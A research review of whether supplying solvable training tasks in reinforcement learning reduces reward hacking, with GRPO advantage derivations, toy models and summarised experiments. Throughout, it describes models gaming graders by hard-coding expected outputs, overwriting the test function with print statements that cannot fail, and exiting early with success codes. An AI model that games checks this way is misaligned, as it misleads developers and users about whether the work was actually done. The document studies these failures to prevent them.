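# Can a steady supply of solvable training tasks reduce reward hacking? Environment scaling and self-generated curricula

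## Why solvable training tasks run out, and what is proposed

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 this way on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. AI developers have since added office work, such as filing reports and building spreadsheets, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI. The grader is usually a set of software tests, a program that compares the answer with a known one, or another language model with a marking scheme. Research papers call training with the first two kinds of grader "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

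An automatic grader checks something narrower than what the developer wants, and training rewards whatever passes the check. A model is reward hacking when it collects the reward without doing what the developer intended. This can happen at any stage of training, but it is a particular worry in the later stages. As a model improves, it eventually masters most of its training tasks and learns nothing more from them. If most of the tasks it can still learn from have flawed graders, further training may mainly teach it to exploit those flaws. A natural response is to keep giving the model new tasks that it can solve honestly some of the time.

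### One coding task, step by step

A task is a prompt with an objective, together with the grader that scores attempts at it. The environment consists of the actions open to the model (writing text, running code, clicking buttons) and the files or software those actions affect. A simple coding task has almost no environment. In the training set used in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), the model receives a description of a programming problem and the first line of the function it must write. Only the grader has access to the unit tests, which are short programs that call the function and check its output, and it uses them only to compute the reward.

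Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the number of days between two dates. It gives two examples: 1 January to 1 March is 60 days in 2024, a leap year, and 59 days in 2023. The model writes 16 separate answers, called rollouts. The grader runs each rollout's code on the unit tests and assigns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. The update then raises the probability of the text in the rollouts that passed and lowers it for those that failed. Real training does this for many tasks at once. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 prompts per round with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts in total.

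Now suppose the task's author carelessly reused the two examples from the prompt as the only unit tests. A rollout that works through the calendar properly will pass, but so will an exploit, such as a two-line function that returns 60 if the year is 2024 and 59 otherwise, although it is wrong for nearly every other pair of dates. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this kind of special-casing among the known ways to hack coding rewards, along with altering or deleting the tests and making the program exit early with a success code. Larger tasks leave room for other exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training its model of that name, describes how the model, when asked to repair an existing codebase, repeatedly found the published fix and built its answer from that.

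Suppose 6 of the 16 rollouts pass, 4 with correct code and 2 with the hard-coded values. The pass rate is 37.5 per cent, while the honest solve rate, the share of rollouts that do what the task intends, is 25 per cent. Only the pass rate affects training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make this precise by sorting all responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones. Expected reward depends on the combined share of correct responses and hacks, not on the split between them, so the average reward can rise while the share of correct responses falls. They observed this in a language model.

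### From pass rate to training signal

How hard an update pushes on a given rollout depends on how the other rollouts on the same task did. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number is the advantage. When rewards are only 1 or 0, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show, it reduces to

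A = (r − p) / √(p(1 − p))

where r is the rollout's own reward and p is the group's pass rate. A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push.

In the date example p is 0.375, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The two hard-coded answers get the same +1.29 as the four correct ones. A passing rollout's advantage also grows as passes become rarer. If only one rollout out of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.87, and the 15 failures each get about −0.26. If that one pass is an exploit, the update makes the exploit much more likely and makes every honest attempt in the group slightly less likely, however close it came to being correct.

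When all 16 rollouts pass, r equals p for each, so the numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same holds when all 16 fail. The denominator is also zero in these cases, so the advantage is set to zero. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model has a chance p of passing on each try, the chance that G rollouts all pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The middle column of the table gives this chance for groups of 16.

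| Chance of passing on one try | Chance that a group of 16 gives no signal | Average rollouts needed for one pass and one fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 90% | 19% | 10 |
| 95% | 44% | 20 |
| 99% | 85% | 100 |

The table is symmetrical, so a task that the model passes 1 per cent of the time wastes as many groups as one it passes 99 per cent of the time. Mahrooghi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the size of the update. The limit is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it is largest when the pass rate p is one half. They present this as a simplified intuition, because the actual size also depends on the question and the model.

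### Saturation and dynamic sampling

During training, the model moves down the rows of that table. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts on which every rollout was correct kept rising in its runs, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch contributed to learning. It proposes dynamic sampling, which generates rollouts for more prompts than the batch needs, discards every group that passed completely or failed completely, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 42 to 50 per cent.

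Dynamic sampling needs more rollouts as the model masters more tasks. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number for a version that keeps trying one prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. The result is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the model's chance of passing, and it gives the last column of the table. The average is three rollouts for a task the model passes half the time and about 100 for a task it passes 99% of the time.

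The method only selects among existing tasks, so it cannot help with saturation, when nearly all rollouts on the available tasks pass. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sorting problems of fixed, low difficulty and saw the share of informative prompts drop to zero. A big dataset delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. *RLVE* also describes ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model whose performance had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 varied problems. Developers may drop a task before its pass rate reaches 100 per cent. One person told Barber and Denain that a task might be dropped at about 70 per cent.

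### Why saturation might favour exploits

Dynamic sampling selects tasks by pass rate alone, keeping those where some of the model's attempts pass and others fail. It therefore keeps both tasks the model sometimes solves honestly and tasks it sometimes passes but only with an exploit. The worry is that as the model learns to solve the honest tasks every time, they drop out of the batch, and the tasks that still give a training signal are increasingly those it passes only with an exploit.

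Suppose a training set has 1,000 tasks. At the start, the model sometimes solves 600 of them honestly. It never solves another 20 honestly, but an exploit occasionally passes the grader. Every attempt at the remaining 380 fails. Dynamic sampling discards those 380, so the exploit-only tasks are 20 of the 620 left, or about 3 per cent. Later, the model has mastered 580 of the 600. If nothing else has changed, including the graders and the available exploits, only 40 tasks still give a signal, and half of them reward only exploits. Because the batch size is fixed, exploit-only tasks now fill about fifteen times as much of each batch as before. Exploit pressure, as the term is used here, has therefore risen, meaning that the updates favour exploits over honest solutions more strongly than before.

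In a real training run, some of the 380 hopeless tasks would become honestly solvable as the model improved, which would slow the shift, and the model would discover exploits for others, which would speed it up. The two kinds of task also overlap, since many tasks that the model can solve honestly have loose graders.

In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thinks it is "surprisingly easy" for even a careful builder to accidentally produce tasks that only an exploit can pass, and gives FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, as an example. The people Barber and Denain interviewed distrust tasks with a pass rate of zero, because such a task may be impossible unless a human has solved it. A single successful exploit removes that warning by raising the pass rate above zero, so the broken task looks like a very hard one that the model has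 begun to solve.

Some direct evidence supports this worry. Wu and Tang trained two small models on medium and hard coding problems and left the test code open to tampering. When correct solutions earned too little reward, both models turned to rewriting the tests. On easier problems, one of the two kept solving honestly. The experiment was small, its loophole was unusually inviting, and its tasks were too hard from the start, whereas the worry is about solvable tasks running out. But in both cases, models earn too little reward from honest solutions.

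### The proposed remedy

If the problem comes from a shrinking supply of frontier tasks, which the current model solves honestly sometimes but not always, the obvious step is to add more. Adding 580 new ones to the example above would bring the exploit-only share back to about 3 per cent. The 20 flawed graders would remain, and the model could still learn from them, but they would again contribute only a small part of each update.

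Part of the appeal is that more direct defences have problems. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes two. Developers can repair the environments, but this becomes harder as environments grow more complex and models more capable. They can also penalise hacking whenever a monitor detects it, at the risk of training the model to hide it. Repair does get results. Xiaomi's team had an agent search its coding environments for exploits until it could find no more, but the search turned up many that the team's existing clean-up had missed.

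Developers have three main ways to keep frontier tasks coming:

- They can buy them from outside companies, in a market where contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.
- They can use procedural generation, in which a program produces unlimited instances of a task and raises the difficulty as the model improves, as Zeng and colleagues do with 400 hand-built environments.
- They can use self-play, in which a model in the role of proposer writes tasks for a solver, often the same model, as in the 2025 system Absolute Zero.

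Frontier tasks, which the model solves some of the time, include both tasks it solves honestly half the time and tasks it solves once in 64 tries, so people who broadly agree on the remedy may want quite different tasks. 1a3orn argues that the best tasks for raising ability are those on which the model almost always fails. An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to rl less*, argues that this practice is a cause of reward hacking, because constant strain leaves the model no room for anything except the score. It proposes tasks that the model passes in about four tries. The post reports no experiment to test its hypothesis, but the advantage formula gives it some support, because an exploit that is the only pass in its group is reinforced much more strongly than one among many honest passes. The order of tasks also seems to matter. Deng and colleagues found in their coding experiments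 that going from easy prompts to hard ones made hacking worse, which is awkward for a remedy that usually involves raising the difficulty as the model improves.

Whether the remedy works therefore depends on the answers to two questions, and evidence on one may not bear on the other. The first is whether a supply of frontier tasks reduces hacking when the graders stay the same. To test this, an experiment must vary the supply of tasks, keep the loopholes fixed, and count exploits separately from honest solutions.

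The second question is whether anyone can keep up such a supply without the graders getting worse. New tasks need new graders, and a developer who needs thousands may check each one less carefully. Zeng and colleagues built their environments by hand partly because self-play can produce incorrect problems or graders. Faulty graders are hard to notice under adaptive difficulty, the usual method, which raises or lowers the level according to the measured pass rate because the honest solve rate is unknown without a separate check. If half the rollouts pass a new task by exploit and none pass it honestly, the task has the same pass rate as an ideal frontier task.

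## Theory: when solvable tasks weaken exploits and when they do not

Under GRPO, the advantage of an exploit depends on how often the model passes the same task by other means, so adding solvable tasks could reduce reward hacking even if the graders stay the same.

### One exploit among 16 rollouts

As before, a single pass among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87. If the model cannot solve the task honestly, that pass is an exploit, and it gets all the positive reinforcement in the group.

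On another task, eight of 16 rollouts are correct and a ninth passes with the same exploit. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when k of N rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of √((N − k)/k), so each of the nine gets √(7/9), or 0.88. The push towards the exploit is less than a quarter as strong as when the exploit is the only pass, and the eight correct rollouts together get eight times as much as the exploit.

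The exploit's advantage is still positive, however. A pass earns 1 and the group average cannot exceed 1, so solvable tasks can shrink a successful exploit's advantage but never make it negative. They do penalise a failed exploit more heavily. Each failure gets an advantage of −1.13 in the group with nine passes, compared with −0.26 in the group with one, so a hard-coded answer that misses one test is penalised more on a task the model often solves than on one it never solves.

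Part of the dilution comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which inflates rare passes. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, gives the lone exploit an advantage of 0.94 and the exploit among honest solutions 0.44, so the ratio between them drops from 4.4 to 2.1. Under GRPO, larger groups inflate rare passes further, and a single pass among 64 rollouts gets 7.94. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does, give 3.75 rather than 3.87 for one pass in 16.

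### A model with one parameter per behaviour

We can see how these pushes add up over many updates by considering a model that can do only three things on a task: solve it honestly with probability h, pass with an exploit with probability e, or fail. Each behaviour has one parameter, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Both kinds of pass earn 1 and a failure earns 0, so the expected reward is h + e.

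Policy gradient training changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. For a softmax, that effect is the behaviour's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. The honest logit therefore rises at the rate h(1 − h − e), and the exploit's logit at the rate e(1 − h − e). Since the difference between the two logits equals log(h/e), subtracting one rate from the other gives

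d/dt log(h/e) = (h − e)(1 − h − e)

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves the result for any number of outcomes. Moya and colleagues use the three-behaviour case as an example.

Training reinforces the more common behaviour more often, so it gains on the rarer one even though both earn the same reward. The factor h − e represents this effect. The other factor, 1 − h − e, is the failure rate, so the shift slows as failures disappear and nearly stops at saturation. The table shows this for a task on which the model starts with five honest passes for every exploit.

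| Pass rate | Honest solutions | Exploits | Honest solutions per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| 50% | 46% | 4% | 12 |
| 90% | 87% | 2.7% | 33 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.9% | 107 |

The exploit's probability first doubles, because honest solutions and exploits both gain at the expense of failures. It then falls because the probabilities must sum to one and honest solutions take up a growing share, even though no update gives the exploit a negative advantage. Under plain policy gradient, raising the pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent takes more than three times as long as raising it from 12 to 90. A developer who dropped the task at a pass rate of about 70 per cent, the figure one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, would leave the exploit at nearly 4 per cent, about twice its starting probability.

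Reversing the starting numbers also reverses the two middle columns. The honest solve rate increases from 2 to 4 per cent and then falls below 1 per cent while the pass rate rises to 99 per cent.

Experiments on tasks with several correct answers show the same tendency. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a softmax policy on a small set of outputs, three of which were correct, and probability concentrated on the correct output the policy had preferred from the start. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found the same effect in language models trained on puzzles with many valid solutions. Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Both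 experiments show competition among correct solutions, so it is an inference that honest solutions and exploits compete in the same way.

Under the formula, the honest lead grows fastest when the honest solve rate, h, is one half, whatever the exploit probability. If the model exploits 5 per cent of the time, the rate of growth is 0.20 at an honest solve rate of 50 per cent and 0.14 at 25 per cent. On a task that the model solves honestly once in 64 tries, the rate is −0.03, because the model exploits the task more often than it solves it honestly. This is a second argument for the LessWrong proposal to use tasks that the model passes in about four tries. The much harder tasks that 1a3orn prefers are safe under the formula only if exploits are even rarer than honest solutions.

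Some methods for keeping a model's answers varied could undo this protection. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often it occurs, which in theory makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. An exploit that earns as much as an honest solution would then end up just as common. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one accepted example of each kind of solution and keep training on all of them equally. If the grader accepts exploits, the stored examples would include them.

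### Shared habits, universal exploits and length

The three-behaviour model is a simplified illustration that gives every task its own parameters. If real models worked like that, adding solvable tasks would affect an exploit on an unsolvable task only by shrinking that task's share of the batch. In practice, a model uses the same weights for all tasks, so what it learns on one can carry over to others.

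A different toy calculation shows what might happen when the model has a single habit for all tasks. Suppose it tries an exploit on a share s of its attempts and works honestly on the rest. Exploit attempts pass with average probability x and honest attempts with average probability a. Under the same kind of training, the log-odds of trying the exploit change in proportion to s(1 − s)(x − a). Whether exploiting becomes more or less common now depends on which approach passes more often, regardless of how often the model tries each one.

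Solvable tasks help by raising a, the pass rate of honest attempts. If exploit attempts pass 30 per cent of the time and honest attempts 20 per cent, the exploit spreads. Adding tasks that raise the honest pass rate to 50 per cent reverses this, provided the exploit works no better on the new tasks. But some exploits, such as rewriting the tests or exiting early with a success code, may work on nearly every task that shares the same loophole. Then x, the exploit's pass rate, is close to 1, and honest attempts can at best match it. Solvable tasks would slow the spread of such an exploit but not reverse it.

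*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes an experiment that gives this formula some support. Egashira and colleagues altered the grader for some arithmetic tasks so that it accepted wrong answers with a particular trigger. The damage to accuracy followed how often the model used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much the trigger improved its reward. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean grader. With the opening word "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A higher honest solve rate should reduce the damage for a similar reason, since a trigger adds less to the chance of passing when the model would probably have passed anyway.

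Random errors are less dangerous because the model cannot learn to trigger them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that with random errors, training still moves in the right direction as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped. Still, a thousand new tasks with random errors may do less harm than a thousand that share one reliable exploit.

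Both toy calculations also ignore length. Honest solutions are often much longer than exploits, just as a date function that works through the calendar is longer than the two-line version. The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token of a short passing answer is reinforced more than each token of a long one. A limit on output length can also cut off an honest solution. Equal rewards therefore do not guarantee equal reinforcement, and the difference will often favour the exploit.

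### Selecting tasks by pass rate

A developer who wants to keep a model supplied with frontier tasks needs a way to find them. One approach is to favour tasks that produce large advantages, a signal that Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, list among those used by earlier curricula. On a task with pass rate p, a share p of the rollouts has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and the rest have −√(p/(1 − p)). Ignoring signs, the average is

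p√((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p)√(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and drops to 0.6 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Half of it is √(p(1 − p)), the quantity in Mahrooghi and colleagues' upper limit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that √(p(1 − p)) is the size of the GRPO update in a simple one-parameter setting. The finite size of a group reduces these values, by about 3 per cent for 16 rollouts at a pass rate of one half.

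The formula contains p but neither h nor e, so a task with 45 per cent honest solutions and 5 per cent exploits gets the same top score as one with those figures reversed. In the three-behaviour model, log(h/e) rises at a rate of 0.20 on the first task and falls at the same rate on the second.

More sophisticated task selection does not necessarily solve this. Gu and colleagues train a separate network to choose the tasks that will most improve the model. But they measure improvement with the same reward that trains the model, so a task that teaches a reliable exploit could count as very useful. Dynamic sampling does not help either, because it only rescales the expected update (*Prompts Live on an Arc*, 2026).

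Adaptive difficulty can fail when an exploit inflates the pass rate used to set the difficulty. Suppose a controller, like the one in *RLVE*, moves the model to harder tasks when the model's pass rate crosses a threshold, here 90 per cent. The model solves 60 per cent of the current tasks honestly, and an exploit turns 80 per cent of its failures into passes. The measured pass rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92 per cent, so the controller raises the difficulty even though the model still cannot solve 40 per cent of the current tasks.

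If the honest solve rate on the harder tasks is 30 per cent and the exploit works as well as before, the pass rate falls only to 86 per cent, but exploits now make up 65 per cent of all passes, up from 35 per cent. Before the promotion, honest solutions were slowly becoming more common relative to exploits, with log(h/e) rising at 0.02. After it, log(h/e) falls at 0.04, so training now favours exploits.

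More generally, if an exploit turns a share x of failures into passes, the model reaches a threshold T once its honest solve rate is (T − x)/(1 − x). In the example, that is 50 per cent instead of 90. If x is 0.9 or higher, the model will move up through every level even if it solves nothing honestly. In self-play, a reward based on the solver's pass rate could train the proposer to write tasks that the solver passes only by exploit. All this assumes that the exploit works equally well at every difficulty, which is plausible for rewriting tests but less so for guessing answers.

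### What a training run reveals about hacking

Moya and colleagues analyse hacking without assuming one parameter per behaviour. They assume instead that the prompts and the grader stay fixed, that the grader never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows gradient flow, which means infinitely small steps along the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let p be the overall pass rate and q the hacked share, the fraction of passes that are exploits. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

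(1 − q)ṗ − pq̇

where a dot marks a rate of change. A rising pass rate adds correct responses, while a rising hacked share takes them away. Their Proposition 3.1 says that training goes through a period of rising reward and falling correctness exactly when pq̇ exceeds (1 − q)ṗ at some moment. For instance, if the pass rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent while the hacked share goes from 30 to 45 per cent, correct responses fall from 42 to 38.5 per cent.

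They also split the growth of the hacked share into two parts. The first, hack bias, is never negative, because exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of passes. The second, leakage, depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than failures also make exploits more likely than correct answers. Leakage can be positive or negative, and if it is negative enough, it outweighs the bias.

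In simulations with a starting pass rate of two thirds, the outcome depended on the initial hacked share. Correctness rose throughout when that share was 10 per cent, rose and then fell at 30 per cent, and fell from the beginning at 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make correctness decline almost at once or not at all. New tasks bring new ways of failing, so their effect on hacking may be hard to predict from solve rates alone.

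Their language-model experiment comes close to testing frontier tasks with a loose grader. Qwen2-0.5B had to convert six digits into twelve by a rule, and the grader checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could exploit the grader by copying the hint, which passed despite being wrong. After supervised training on a mixture of correct, copied and failing answers, the model was correct 30.5 per cent of the time and hacked 39.1 per cent of the time. Twenty rounds of GRPO then raised the pass rate from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent and cut correct answers to 2.2 per cent, with the same pattern in all five runs.

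Hacking took over even though the model could solve these tasks honestly almost a third of the time. The setup favoured the exploit, because supervised training had taught the model to copy the hint. But the result agrees with the three-behaviour model, in which a frontier task gives no protection against hacking if the exploit starts out more common than the honest solution.

A developer might not be able to detect this from the training data. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same grader. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are exploits. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the prompts, rollouts, rewards and updates have the same distribution. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the cases apart. Even a developer who knows that exploits exist cannot identify them from the record, because swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit"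 among the accepted answers leaves it unchanged.

The same argument rules out a guaranteed fix based on the record alone, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because an update that reduces exploits under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other. These results are about guarantees, so a monitor with more information about the task, such as its instructions, may still succeed. Moya and colleagues exclude curricula from their equations because changing the prompts can change p and q without any training. But their argument about the record seems to extend to a curriculum based only on pass rates, since it would choose the same tasks under either labelling.

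Their solution is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness. They use the results to estimate the direction of parameter change that makes exploits more likely, remove the component that would alter the overall pass rate, and move the parameters the opposite way. For a small step, this correction doesn't change how fast the pass rate grows, so any probability it takes from exploits goes to correct answers. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the ordinary reward's push towards exploits.

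In the digit task, this correction raised correctness to 97.2 per cent when every accepted answer was audited, about 293 per run. Auditing a quarter of them, about 72 per run, still gave 95.2 per cent. A simpler correction that skipped the removal step ended up about as accurate but took longer. With full auditing, it had reached 65.6 per cent after five rounds, compared with 85.0 per cent for the first correction. The audits in this experiment were always right, which is easy to arrange for strings of digits and much harder for large software tasks.

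### Conditions for the remedy to work

On this theory, adding solvable tasks should reduce hacking if honest solutions are more common than exploits on those tasks. If the model can reuse an exploit across tasks, honest attempts must also pass more often than exploit attempts. Both conditions can hold when a loophole affects only a few tasks, like the reused examples in the date problem. If the model can overwrite the test file on every task, the second condition probably fails no matter how many solvable tasks the developer adds, so it makes sense to close such loopholes first. Training runs that vary task difficulty can test whether these conditions hold outside toy models.

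The new tasks also have to arrive early. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove, for a model with one logit per behaviour, that the training signal for a behaviour approaches zero as its probability does. This helps while the exploit is rare. If the model has already switched to exploiting and solves a task honestly only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing an honest solution to reinforce.

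Graders have to remain accurate as the tasks become harder and the model improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a grader that works without reference answers rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent on the easiest. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent. Rejecting correct answers reduces the reward for honest work, and accepting wrong ones gives exploits more chances to succeed, so a task can be at the right difficulty for the model and still be too hard for its grader.

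Finally, the developer needs to estimate the honest solve rate, which means checking some passing rollouts by other means. The sample can be small. In the example of the 90 per cent threshold, a random sample of 50 passing rollouts would contain about 17 exploits, which would be enough to show that the model was not ready for harder tasks.

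## Training experiments: task difficulty and the onset of reward hacking

A direct way to test the theory is to train a model several times with the same loophole, changing only how many of the tasks it can solve. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this with three sets of programming problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

### Easier problems, same loophole

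The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. The model never sees this function, but if it writes its own with the same name, its version replaces the real tests. If this works, the model earns the same reward as for a correct solution. The researchers did not tell the model to cheat or train it on examples of cheating beforehand.

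The hard set contained 992 problems, which the model solved 20 per cent of the time on average before training. The medium and easy sets were the same size, with starting averages of 38 and 49 per cent. Each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so the model went through the set about six and a half times. Wong and colleagues trained ten times on each set with different random seeds. They counted a run as hacked when exploits outnumbered correct answers, or when correctness fell below half its starting level.

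All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. Hacking also began 70 steps later on average on the easy set (p < 0.001). When the model did hack, it kept more of its ability after training on the easy set, scoring about 4 percentage points higher on a common test set with the loophole closed (p = 0.03). The paper gives no p-value for the difference in the number of hacked runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives about 0.09, so the evidence is stronger for a delay than for fewer hacked runs.

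The average solve rate does not show how many frontier tasks each set contained. A set averaging 49 per cent could consist of problems the model solves about half the time, or of nearly equal numbers of problems it always solves and problems it never solves. The researchers removed problems that the model had solved on all 16 attempts from the hard set, but apparently not from the other two. Problems the model always solves give no training signal under GRPO, so some of the delay may come from smaller updates rather than from competition with honest solutions.

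On average, the model was solving about 35 per cent of the problems in the hard set when hacking began. Many of these problems were therefore frontier tasks, yet all ten runs still hacked. This fits the theory's caveat about exploits that work on every task, since an overwrite can pass nearly every time and honest attempts passed only about a third of the time.

### Changing the reward for honest work

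Easy and hard problems differ in more than how often the model solves them, so the comparison above can't isolate the effect of honest reward. Wu and Tang came closer to isolating it. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. In one experiment, they kept the problems and the loophole the same and lowered the limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update from 50 to as few as 10. Both models started hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

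In Wu and Tang's runs on harder problems, both models often rewrote the tests in the first ten or so steps, but their own code failed the new tests. Since this earned little reward, the models went back to solving problems honestly. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail. This happened in all five runs with each model. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 per cent of test problems when it had access to the tests. Without access it solved only 1.2 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for a copy trained without the loophole.

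Limiting correct rollouts only removes honest reward, so it doesn't show that adding more than usual would help. Wong and colleagues added honest reward by giving partial credit for each test a solution passed. This lowered the average advantage of the first 50 exploits in a run, as the advantage formula predicts. But hacking began only slightly later, which was not a statistically significant difference, and it eventually became about as common. A full-credit exploit still earns more reward than a partly correct solution, which may explain why lowering the advantage had so little effect.

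### When the tasks are too easy

None of these experiments started with tasks the model had already mastered, which is the situation behind the worry about saturation. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, includes two conditions that did.

The company trained Llama-3.2-1B for 100 steps to write short texts that met explicit requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The model also earned a hidden bonus whenever its text contained the word "silver", which was unrelated to the task. The training reward was a weighted sum of this bonus and a visible score for meeting the requirements. The researchers varied how the model earned the visible score and recorded when half the texts contained "silver".

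| How the model earned the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meet only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

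The bonus came to dominate training sooner when the task was impossible or already mastered than when the model could still improve. If every rollout gets the same visible score, that score cancels out when GRPO compares them, and only the hidden word makes their rewards differ. The result supports the proposed remedy of supplying solvable tasks that the model has not yet mastered, since tasks that are too easy or too hard leave the exploit as the main source of training signal.

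However, the post gives a single figure for each condition and reports no repeated runs, so a gap of seven steps, such as the one between 51 and 58, may be noise. Moderate difficulty also delayed the takeover but did not prevent it. In addition, a text can contain "silver" and still meet the requirements, whereas a model that overwrites the tests doesn't need to solve the problem. The experiment shows how a bonus behaves when the main reward stops varying, which is only part of what happens when a model chooses between cheating and solving the problem.

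### The order of the tasks

Deng and colleagues tested whether starting with easy tasks holds back hacking, using the same kind of loophole, also on Qwen3-4B and 992 LeetCode problems. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts are hacks. They count rollouts that overwrite the tests with harmful ones as hacks even when the solution is correct, so their onset steps aren't directly comparable with those of Wong and colleagues.

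The onset of reward hacking can vary a lot between repeated runs of the same recipe, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict its distribution before training. SimHack starts from a large sample of the untrained model's answers, which gives the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each problem. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and weights them much as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Records of real runs determine the size of these adjustments. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of onset steps.

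After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight training recipes on the 4B model with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5 per cent. For one recipe, which had a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. A run that never reaches onset counts as reaching it at the last step, so the zero error probably means that most runs with that recipe never reached onset.

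The simulator is useful partly because the initial hacking rate doesn't reliably predict when onset will occur. Prime Intellect found that the more common a hidden word was before training, the sooner it took over, but Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach onset.

They then compared eight orders of the same problems. Four were simple baselines: random, most hackable first, most hackable last, and easiest first. The other four were hand-made orders that looked promising in the simulator. In real training, the easiest-first order reached onset earlier than many of the others. The hand-made orders reached it 96.6 per cent later than the baselines on average, so training ran almost twice as long before hacking dominated. Until then, their rate of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. These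 orders suited one set of problems and one model, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search for a different run.

More rollouts per prompt also made reward hacking start at an earlier training step. If the model hacks a problem once in 200 attempts, the chance of at least one hack is 8 per cent in a group of 16 rollouts and 27 per cent in a group of 64. But every step used 16 prompts, so a step with 64 rollouts per prompt used four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. Hacking that started at an earlier step therefore did not necessarily start after less computation.

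### Matching difficulty to the model

Easier problems delayed hacking in one study, but putting easy problems first hastened it in the other. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers become too rare to compete with exploits the model has already discovered. This explanation would reconcile the two results.

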